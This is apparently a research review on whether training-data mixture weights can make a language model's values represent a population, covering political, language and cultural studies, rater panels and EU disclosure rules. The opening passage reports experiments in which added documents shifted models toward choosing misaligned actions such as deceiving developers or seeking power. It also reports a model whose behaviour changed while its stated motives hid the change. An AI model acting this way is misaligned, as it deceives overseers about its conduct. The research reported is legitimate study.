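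The experiment shows that 1% of the training text can change a model's answers about how it would act. It does not show that reweighting human opinion would have a similar effect, because the researchers added new text about the conduct of AI systems and did not change the balance of people's views. There is reason to expect a smaller effect for opinions. A question addressed to an AI assistant closely matches documents about AI assistants, so those documents influence the answer more than their weight suggests. The synthetic documents also had little competition, since few other texts describe an AI system choosing between honesty and power. Training data already contain an enormous number of arguments about abortion and taxes. About 6% of the documents in Dolma 3 lean left or right, so an extra 1% would shift the balance without dominating it.

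### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with added documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The difference was still large at 25 points, down from 36 before post-training.

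The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. If something similar happens with opinions, upsampling a view during pretraining could have the opposite of the intended effect after post-training, so a developer would need to test the finished assistant as well as the base model.

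Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be very fragile. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out work by rules such as giving priority to crews with fewer voyages that year. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter.

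Either motive could have produced the examples. When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two motives conflict, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Another copy, midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and fine-tuned on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined which motive each model learned from the examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chooses a cheaper crew over the one indicated by the charter. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning had overridden 190 million tokens of midtraining. In the reverse experiment, 2% of examples favouring the charter reduced how often the other model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

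The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit, so questions about its motives would not have revealed that its behaviour had changed.

Midtraining also only partly made up for gaps in the fine-tuning examples. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases if its midtraining had included documents about the charter, and in 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses with documents that only described the clauses.

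### Why the results differ

The two studies are compatible if post-training overrides what a model learned earlier mainly where the two conflict. Tice and colleagues' post-training safety examples mostly cover toxic language and dangerous user requests. They rarely cover whether an AI system should deceive its developers or seek power, so what the model had learned about those choices could remain.

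Treating mixture weights as a prior helps explain why so few contrary examples are enough. If a model follows the charter 90% of the time, its prior odds are in effect nine to one that a dispatcher cares about the charter. The 8,028 ambiguous examples do not change those odds, because both motives predict them equally well. If each contrary example is ten times as likely to come from a profit-seeking dispatcher, two of them would turn nine to one for the charter into about eleven to one against it, and 164 would make the profit motive practically certain. An ideal learner would then almost never follow the charter, so the real models kept slightly more of the effect of their midtraining than this calculation predicts.

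The studies also measured different things. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two described actions, which is closer to asking about motives than to watching a model do a job. Stated motives also persisted in the dispatcher experiment. Some of the persistence that Tice and colleagues found may therefore be in their models' stated choices, and the models' behaviour in a realistic task might be less stable.

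The type of post-training also matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced example assignments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, the advantage from charter documents fell from 34 percentage points to 8. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew. Other studies they cite had mixed results. In an Anthropic study, the benefits of documents about the company's constitution for its models lasted through reinforcement learning, while in an OpenAI study, midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training.

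This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model more representative through pretraining weights, because post-training data has political content too. Ceron and colleagues count 2.6% of the example conversations used for Olmo 3 as leaning left or right, and 86% of those as leaning left. The comparison with the 2% in the dispatcher experiment is loose, because a conversation can have a political slant without the assistant taking a side. But a developer who balanced the pretraining text and then used these conversations could easily lose much of the benefit.

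It is unclear how much post-training influences a model's political views. Olmo 3's stances leaned the same way before and after post-training, and their correlation with the training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views on the Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. The difference may be because the court cases are a narrower subject, since example conversations probably mention migration or welfare far more often than a particular court ruling.

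Post-training can also hide political content without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version by strengthening internal features linked to partisan positions. A measure of partisanship inside the model shifted by the same amount in both versions. The base model then wrote partisan text, but the post-trained one still produced balanced answers on subjects such as abortion. The test covered one model and 12 prompts. If the pattern is general, reweighting political text could change what a model learns about politics but have little visible effect on an assistant trained to stay neutral.

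### Selecting text by the values it expresses

A developer could try to weight documents directly by the values in them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people's values along ten dimensions, such as power, tradition, benevolence and security. A person, a country or a model then has a position in a ten-dimensional space. They calculated positions for about 95,000 people and 106 models from 242 items in the World Values Survey.

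In one proposal, the developer chooses a target position, scores each candidate training document by its distance from the target, and keeps those within a fixed radius. The developer also downsamples documents that reinforce the unwanted orientation. Continued pretraining on the resulting data should then move the model towards the target.

Zhang and colleagues describe continued pretraining as a last resort, for values that methods requiring fewer resources cannot change, and they appear not to have tried it. For each of ten values in two small models, they looked for the method that required the fewest resources to shift the value by a meaningful amount. They assigned 12 of the 20 cases to prompting, 2 to step-by-step reasoning and 5 to fine-tuning. That left only one case, tradition in Qwen2.5-7B, for continued pretraining, because the other three methods had not shifted it enough. They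 report a 100% success rate for this category on a second dataset, but this means only that the other methods failed again.

Zhang and colleagues also do not explain how to score a novel or a news report. The formula that calculates a model's position takes answers on a survey's response scale. Many documents express no values, and others describe values that their writers reject.

Keeping only text near a single target would make a model less representative of the range of views in a population, even if every document were scored perfectly. If the target is a country's average, the filter removes the views furthest from it. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 21 models they examined most closely already showed less variation than any national population in the survey. To match a population, a developer would have to choose documents whose positions vary as much as people's do.

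The most useful missing experiment is a simpler one. A researcher could take one base model, give several copies a short final stage of training with different balances of human-written opinion, and apply the same post-training to each. Comparing the copies' survey answers, and their behaviour when users ask for advice, would show whether the weights had any lasting effect. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end processor. At the same rate, a final stage of a billion tokens would take only about 40 hours.

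## Whether giving a language more weight brings in its speakers' values

Language is the easiest trait of a writer for a developer to identify, so developers could use language weights as a substitute for weights on groups of people. For example, a developer who thinks a model sounds too American could upsample Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. This would work only if text in a language expresses its speakers' values and a model trained on more of that text comes to express them too. Studies of finished models mostly find that being good at a language does not guarantee a match with its speakers' values, but few can explain why.

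### Language, culture and values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Geert Hofstede's distinction between practices (what people do) and values (what they believe). A model can write fluent Hindi without having learned that many Indians find it rude to pass the salt with the left hand. Even a model that has learned this can answer questions about God, work and marriage more like an American than an Indian.

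A model's knowledge of a culture is weak evidence about the model's values. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual models, reports that adding synthetic text about regional cultures to the pretraining mixture raised scores on three tests of local knowledge. Developers can probably use such text to improve a model's knowledge of a culture, but a model that can answer exam questions about Turkey does not necessarily express opinions common in Turkey.

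### What the text in a language is about

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, place and cultural content. They define cultural content broadly, including customs, preferences and stereotypes as well as mentions of food and holidays. The table shows how common cultural content is in four of the datasets.

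| Dataset | Stage of training | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction training | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 0.8% |

Part of the drop after pretraining comes from a change of subject, since mathematics makes up 42% of the labelled instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data. But even if the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining data, the published figures imply a cultural share of only about 26%. The remaining gap may partly be an artefact of the labelling. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. People also often disagreed with each other, and with the labelling model, about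 what counts as cultural.

Sahu and colleagues tested what multilingual data adds by starting with English and adding the other languages from largest to smallest. The number of places in the data kept growing, but the share of cultural content stopped rising.

Their pretraining sample also gives a rough idea of what nearly equal language weights would do, because it contains 100,000 documents in English and about 10,000 in each other language. Asian and European places still dominate it. Of the 50 places that appear most often in the cultural documents, only one is in Africa and one is in South America.

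The imbalance continues within each language. Among Spanish documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% are about Spain and 13% about Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Among Portuguese documents, 74% are about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. A language weight cannot correct these ratios, because it multiplies all text in that language by the same factor. The percentages also reflect the places the documents are about, not where the writers are from, so a German travel blog about Peru counts as Peruvian.

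### From training text to outputs

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced a model's descriptions of 110 cultures back to its training data. They prompted OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model, to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each culture would probably eat or wear. For each food or garment the model named, they searched the pretraining data for documents that closely connect it with the culture. They counted an association as memorised if these documents made up an unusually large share of all documents mentioning the item, compared with the shares for other cultures.

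By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments. It produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some of the rarest. For the rest, it gave generic items, such as T-shirts, or items from cultures that appeared more often, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

This is good evidence that the amount of text about a culture affects what a model writes about it. But the training data is mostly English, so the result is about how often English text mentions Malaysia rather than the amount of Malay text. A developer who wants a model to describe Malaysian life better in English might get more from upsampling English documents about Malaysia than from giving Malay more weight. The study covers food and clothing, and opinions may be harder to learn from mentions, since a writer can describe a country at length without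 sharing its people's views.

### Finished models and national surveys

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They prompted three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models to write the replies a group of people might give to a survey on topics such as family, religion and the environment. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country, so the language was the only clue to who the people were. Another model sorted the replies into for and against. The researchers then correlated the share of replies in favour of each topic with the share of real respondents in favour in the joint World Values Survey and European Values Survey.

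Among the Gemma models, those with higher scores on language benchmarks matched the survey more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched worse. The highest correlations with the survey were about 0.4. Most of the countries in the study correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so a neighbouring country's average opinions would probably have predicted Dutch values better than any of the models answering in Dutch.

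Some of the mismatch is noise. How consistently a model answered when the researchers repeated a topic was the best predictor of a close match, and all six models were less consistent than repeated samples of human respondents.

The models' answers also leaned towards American opinion, but how much varied by language. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The amount of text in each language does not explain this order, because the web contains far more Dutch than Danish. The study also cannot show what changing the weights would do, because neither company publishes its language weights.

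Agarwal and colleagues compared six models trained specifically for India ("Indic" models) with six global ones, using ten questions from the World Values Survey that place each country on a two-dimensional map of values. When the questions were in English and did not mention India, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indic model was. With some other prompts, one Indic model, Sarvam-M, was closer to the average Indian than the average American was, but the global model that its developers had started from was even closer.

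A further test used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, taken from another international survey. With English prompts, three Indic models leaned significantly towards American opinion and the other three were roughly neutral. With Hindi prompts, two models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, but only by 7% and 4% of the maximum possible.

A model may be closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion and still be far from both. One survey question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% called it very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so its answers would vary much less than people's answers in either country.

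These results are better evidence about late fine-tuning than about pretraining weights. Several of the Indic models started as global models, and the developers of at least three trained them on instructions machine-translated from English. Such training can even reduce a model's knowledge of India. Gajendra answered 45% of questions about Indian customs correctly, compared with 57% for the Llama 2 model it was built on. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is a lack of Indian text in pretraining, but they could not vary the amount.

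Their writing experiment suggests that part of the problem is a model's default behaviour. When 115 Indians wrote short essays, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M, 92% of its first suggestions for a favourite food or public figure were not Indian, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. In another group, the researchers told the model that it was assisting an Indian user, and all of its first suggestions were Indian. Sarvam-M had therefore learned about Indian food and celebrities but seldom suggested them unless told the user was Indian. Even with that information, its descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

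### Evidence that language and origin matter

Other studies do find that a model's answers follow the language of the question. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, with no cultural cues. They gave these to five models in six languages, translated the answers into English and used another model to classify each answer by the culture it reflected. For most answers, the classification matched the original language.

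This fits the averaging account of an ideal model. However, a currency or the name of a health service alone could reveal an answer's origin. The experiment shows that language brings in local context, which is useful to someone asking for advice, but it does not show whose values the advice reflects.

A model's country of origin seems to matter too. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) collected 281 statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. They scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. As groups, the models differed in much the same ways as Americans and Chinese people do. The comparison uses only the statements on which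 the two groups disagreed, which makes the gaps look larger but should not change their direction. With only two models per country, one unusual model can strongly affect its group's result. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Chinese models, was closer to the American pattern on several dimensions.

Models from different countries also differ in more than their language mix. A Chinese developer may use more Chinese text, but it also chooses its own filters, annotators and post-training, and works under Chinese law. Negru and colleagues found that switching the prompt between English and Chinese made no significant difference to most scores. They suspect that post-training has more influence than pretraining, though they did not test this.

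Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, cite several studies in which training on text in a culture's main language brought a model's answers closer to that culture. But when they tested whether four models could tell which stereotypes people recognise in the United States, the Netherlands and China, prompts in a language other than the local one did better in 9 of 12 combinations of model and country. If the local language simply activated local knowledge, local-language prompts should usually have done better. Adding more local-language training data did not steadily improve results either.

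### Controlled experiments with languages

Controlled experiments have shown that the content of training text can change a model's values, at least before further post-training. The equivalent experiment for languages would be to train several models that differ only in the share of one language, then compare their answers with a survey of that language's speakers. No published pretraining study seems to have done this. Foroutan and colleagues trained a series of this kind, with English shares from 0 to 100%, but studied loss and benchmark scores.

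The closest pretraining experiment is *Double Trouble* by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026). They trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters, on English alone or on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages. They then used the models' internal representations of 1,000 English concepts to calculate where each concept falls between pairs of opposites, such as individual and collective or sacred and secular. For example, a model might place "wedding dress" nearer to white or to red.

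Adding a language changed these positions by more than they usually vary between English-only models with different random starting points. This held on average for every added language, whether both models had the same amount of English or the same total amount of training. A second language can therefore affect how a model represents ideas in English, which would not happen in an ideal model that kept the languages separate.

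Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the changes affect what the models write or bring the models closer to the views of the added language's speakers. They also trained only one model for each bilingual condition and always gave the second language half of the training, so the experiment cannot show how the effect depends on the weight.

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, measured survey answers, but after fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned copies of Google's mT5 on the same passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The models then completed 237 statements in 13 languages, based on the World Values Survey, by choosing between options such as "important" and "unimportant".

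Further training on as few as 2,000 sentences of religious text changed between 9 and 43% of the answers, but on average only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. Because the passages were translations of each other, the experiment separates the effect of a language from the effect of what people write in it, and the language alone made little difference. This is weak evidence that giving a language more weight by adding translated text may not bring in its speakers' values. It is weak because the choice of text also had only a minor effect, and much of the change may come from giving a small model any further training.

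### Four explanations for the mismatch

Giving a language more weight could fail to bring in its speakers' values for at least four reasons. Each reason predicts a different result, so the right comparison could isolate it.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Much of the text is a translation or describes other countries | Train on local and translated text in the same language, in equal amounts |
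| The people who write in the language are not typical of its speakers | Compare the model with the opinions in its training text as well as with a survey |
| The model carries over values from English | Vary the amount of English while keeping the other language's text the same |
| Post-training replaces what the model learned earlier | Compare the base model with the finished assistant |

Most of the recent studies tested only finished assistants, so they cannot separate post-training from the other three explanations. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) tested early multilingual models that had no post-training as assistants, and found no significant correlation between their answers and the World Values Survey. Choenni and colleagues likewise found that mT5's answers correlated poorly with the survey before they fine-tuned the model. Post-training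 therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless those models failed only because they were too weak to answer such questions.

Transfer from English is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their choices with those of people who had judged the dilemmas in the same language. The match was best in English, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and worst in Hindi, at 0.32. In the explanations given by one of the models, weighing consequences was the most common kind of moral reasoning in every language except Hindi, including Arabic and Chinese, where the researchers had expected more local variation.

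A shared style of reasoning could come from English text, from post-training or from similar arguments in all the languages. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its answers, and found that the matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer. This result does not rule out English as the source, because the search finds only exact wording and would miss an idea that the model had learned in English and expressed in Hindi.

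*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no convincing evidence that multilingual models capture moral differences between countries better than models trained on one language. This suggests that adding languages is not enough to bring in more values, but it is consistent with all four explanations.

Unrepresentative writers are the hardest problem to solve with language weights, because upsampling Hindi text doesn't change the mix of opinions within it. Repeating Xu and colleagues' Supreme Court comparison with Hindi documents and an Indian survey would show whether models differ from Hindi speakers because they fail to reproduce what Hindi writers say, or because they accurately reproduce the views of unrepresentative writers.

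## Whether developers should weight for representativeness

Nobody yet knows how far mixture weights can make a model's values more representative, but developers have to choose weights for every new model anyway. The case for choosing representative ones has four steps:

1. Every mixture gives some people's writing more influence than other people's, so developers have no neutral option.
2. The choice affects many people who had no part in it.
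3. A choice like that should answer to the people it affects.
4. Developers should therefore set the weights so that a model's values represent those people.

### Whether any mixture is neutral

Proportional sampling is a convention rather than a neutral choice, since somebody decided what went into the collection being sampled. Developers who choose weights for capability have a better claim to neutrality because they are not trying to promote anyone's opinions, and most people would judge them less harshly than developers who were. But their intentions do not change the effect of the weights on the model. The best Olmix mixtures cut web pages about religion by more than half because those pages did little for benchmark scores, and a developer who knows this and keeps the mixture has accepted the cut.

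No data mixture is neutral, but this matters only if realistic mixtures lead to different assistants. They may not, because existing pretraining datasets have similar political leanings and a little post-training can override what a model learned earlier. Researchers have yet to run the experiments needed to find out.

### Who has a claim to a say

Many people have had no part in the choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people whose web pages are in training data often do not know it, and that most users have little influence over a model's design. A model can also affect people who never use it, such as patients whose doctors use one to take clinical notes.

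People affected by a decision do not always have a right to a say in it. A newspaper's editorial line affects its readers and the politicians it covers, but neither group is entitled to set it, and readers can buy a different paper. People have a stronger claim to a say when a few similar products reach most of the public and their influence is rarely noticed. The most popular assistants fit this description quite well, but a small model for mathematics does not, so any duty to represent people would fall mainly on the largest developers.

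Writers might have a separate claim because they supplied the training material. That is a better argument for paying them or letting them withdraw their work than for giving them influence over a model's values. It could also conflict with other people's claims, since it would favour people who have published a lot over people who are affected by the model but have written nothing.

### From having a say to matching opinion

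Developers can be accountable to the public for a model's training mixture without making the mixture mirror public opinion. Voters in a democracy have some control over what schools teach, but few people think biology lessons should divide their time between evolution and creationism according to a poll. If people could choose the training mixture, they might well ask for more science and less of other people's political views. A developer who still matched the mixture to the public's political views would then be overriding the people the policy was supposed to serve.

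The argument therefore needs the further premise that, on some questions, a model's default answers should match the spread of opinion in a population. This is most plausible for disagreements about values that no expert could settle, such as how much adults owe their ageing parents. It is implausible for factual questions such as whether vaccines are safe. Mixture weights are a poor tool for separating the two kinds of question, because upsampling a source gives more weight to everything in it.

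### Bad values and moral learning

Representative values may also be bad. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that matched American opinion that year would have given disapproving answers nearly every time. Later models would have reflected the change in opinion only after it had happened, without contributing to it. Averaging also gives unexamined views the same weight as views formed over years of experience.

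Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a method intended to preserve what people have learned. A chatbot interviews participants about a difficult request and records what each would pay attention to in answering it. Participants then see pairs of these values and judge which is wiser for that situation. Their judgements form a network, called a moral graph, in which some values rank highest.

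One of their test cases is a Christian girl who asks for advice about an abortion. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate gave values that are easier to reconcile than their politics. One value was to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was to help her find people in her life with more experience. An assistant can do both in one answer. A model that averaged "pro-choice" and "pro-life" text would instead sometimes argue for one side and sometimes for the other.

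In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled those people as experts.

A defender of representativeness can reply that this method also depends on it, because the result depends on which participants decide what is wise. A representative sample from 1958 might have ranked racial separation as wise. The method applies representation to the people judging the answers instead of to the answers themselves, which seems an improvement because participants consider each other's reasons. But Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on a moral graph to future work, and mixture weights would be too coarse to implement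 one.

### The cost in capability

Representative weights could make a model less capable, which would also hurt the people they are meant to help. A farmer who asks about a crop disease probably cares more about a correct answer than about whether the model shares local views on marriage. The risk is greatest for groups with little text, because giving that text a large weight means repeating it many times in training.

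The evidence suggests that moderate changes to the weights do little harm to capability. Parmar and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of English from sources such as web pages, news and books. Weights they set by hand, according to how good each source seemed, gave an average benchmark score of 65.9. The more even weights from UniMax, with each source limited to one epoch, gave 67.1. These sources are kinds of text, not groups of people, so the result shows only that developers can depart from their intuitions about quality without losing capability.

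When developers weight languages, the same choice often improves both capability and representation. In tests by Chung and colleagues, UniMax helped Bengali much more than it hurt English. The two goals conflict more for groups who share a language with everyone else, because adding more of their text might change the model's opinions without making it more useful to them.

A developer could limit the loss of capability by considering only mixtures with good benchmark scores. But few benchmarks test what a particular group uses a model for, so they are an imperfect guide to how much the loss would harm that group. The developer could also ask the group's members how much capability they would give up for better representation.

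### Defaults and steering

Another objection is that people may not want a model with average opinions. If half a population is devout and half is secular, a model that matches the population will give each user the wrong kind of advice about half the time. A model that can give advice from whichever outlook the user asks for would serve everyone better. On contested political questions, it could set out the main positions without expressing a view.

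The weights would then still matter, but their purpose would change. A developer would aim for coverage by giving each group a minimum weight, which is much easier than matching shares of the population or of opinion.

The best reply is that most people never steer the model. Sarvam-M rarely suggested Indian food or celebrities to Indian writers until researchers told it where the user was from. Ziems and colleagues describe tools that store personal details or draw on a community's shared knowledge, which could do some steering automatically. These tools would help with food and celebrities, but on politics they might mostly tell users what those users already believe. A user with no stored details would still get the model's default answers.

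### Representative raters instead of representative text

If defaults matter, post-training may be a better place to set them. Many developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether a more representative set of raters leads to a better model. The method uses sortition, which means selecting people by lottery, as many citizens' assemblies do.

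Suppose a pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten must have four graduates and six non-graduates. A fair lottery gives each graduate a 5% chance of selection and each non-graduate a 30% chance. The developer can draw one panel and train only on its ratings, a method Sana and colleagues call a Hard Panel. Or the developer can use a Soft Panel, which keeps everyone's ratings and weights them by these chances, so each non-graduate counts six times as much as each graduate. In this example, the Soft Panel gives the same result as post-stratification. When there are more characteristics to balance, an algorithm searches for the lottery that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible.

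The pool was 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers for PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' demographics. The quotas matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on different sets of ratings and asked each copy 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from 75 principles for AI systems that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and it also ranked the answers.

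| Ratings used for training | Raters | Comparisons | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the values of a representative public.

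The Hard Panel's lead is difficult to attribute to representativeness alone. The researchers prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if balance among raters explained the lead, the two models should have done about equally well. The panels also differ in size, and because all the models trained for the same number of steps, the Hard Panel model went through its comparisons about 20 times and the unweighted model twice. As a partial check, the researchers stopped the Hard Panel and US sample models early, and the ranking did not change. Still, the Soft Panel's two-point advantage is probably the better estimate of what weighting adds, though it also includes the effect of stopping people who gave many ratings from counting more than people who gave few.

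The population and the test also have limits. The panel had American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. The test's 75 principles come from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Klingefjord and colleagues criticise for producing vague statements such as "The AI should be fun".

Even so, this approach has clear advantages over reweighting pretraining text. A few thousand comparisons cost far less than a pretraining run. Raters know they are being asked for their judgement, and they judge the answers a model actually gives, whereas a blog post from 2012 is at best indirect evidence of how its writer would want an assistant to behave. The main drawback is that developers must collect personal data about raters, which few public datasets include. Sana and colleagues also acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. And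 raters can only choose among answers the model can write, so they cannot make up for outlooks it never learned in pretraining.

### Power over opinion

A method for matching a model to public opinion could also match it to opinions that someone wants the public to hold. If a developer can search for mixture weights that reproduce Brazilians' answers to a survey, a government can replace those answers with the ones it would like Brazilians to give and run the same search. Small shifts in a popular assistant's defaults could reach hundreds of millions of people, and few of them would notice.

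Developers already have this power, however, and would keep it even if they refused to measure a model's values. A public target at least lets anyone check the model by comparing its answers with the survey. But this safeguard is only as good as the survey. Where people are afraid to criticise their government, a model that matches their recorded answers will reproduce their self-censorship and still pass the check.

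The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 is a useful test case of deliberately removing opinions from training data. According to Spliethöver and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek's 2024 report, the company filtered out data that reflected views specific to the United States, and the model then did worse on US-focused tests of alignment. They mention this in one sentence and give no scores, so it is evidence that the filter had an effect but not of how large it was.

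One could defend the filter as a step towards neutrality. American views are over-represented online, and there is no special reason for a model to reflect them if its users live elsewhere. If the correct answers on the tests are based on American opinion, the lower scores are not evidence of worse moral judgement. Keeping the American text would not have been neutral either, because a developer who tunes weights to raise MMLU scores also rewards agreement with American moral standards, if only slightly.

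But removing one group's views increases the share of everyone else's. Suppose that 40% of the passages on a disputed question express American views, 10% Chinese views and 50% other views. Without the American passages, the Chinese share rises to 17% and the rest to 83%. A developer could avoid this by removing disputed views from every region equally, but would then have to decide which views are regional and which are common sense. For example, the belief that adults should choose their own spouses could be classed as American, Western or universal. Any answer is a value judgement, and so was the decision to use the filter. That decision may have been reasonable, but outsiders can debate it only because DeepSeek disclosed it.

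### What outsiders can check

Most developers disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items of information they publish, including the languages and domains that make up their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the areas with the least disclosure. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers replaced many of the items and added new companies, but several companies had stopped publishing information they used to release.

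The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

- The amount of text, in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.
- The languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official languages.
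- The names of large public datasets.
- The websites in the top 10% by amount of text collected, for data that the developer crawled itself. Small companies can list fewer.
- Regional or demographic features of the data, if this information is relevant and easy to obtain.

The template explicitly does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. GPT-3 and Olmo 3 would fall into the same size range, although Olmo 3's main run was about twenty times as long. A developer who gave Hindi a weight of 0.1% and one who gave it 10% could both list Hindi without stating the weight. Developers could also omit filters like DeepSeek's. The section on data processing covers the removal of illegal content but not other ways of selecting data, although developers who use only part of a public dataset must describe in general terms how they chose that part.

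Leaving out the data mixture is hard to reconcile with one of the European Commission's own aims, to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. The Commission left it out to protect trade secrets, which is a fair concern about a full training recipe. But a table of weights by language and broad topic would reveal much less, and several smaller developers already publish more than that.

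Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The EU could not yet penalise anyone. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the requirement on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

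The European Commission's new powers go beyond the public summary of training data. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. Regulators could presumably use such requests to examine mixture weights in confidence, but the AI Act's rules on training summaries give them no standard for judging whether the weights are fair.

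### Voting on the mixture

One way to get such a standard is to ask people what they want. Bachmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders vote on the types of data in a mixture. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and treat the mixture as a portioning problem, in which each voter proposes a way to divide a fixed total and a rule combines the proposals. In a separate vote, people could name types of data to exclude altogether.

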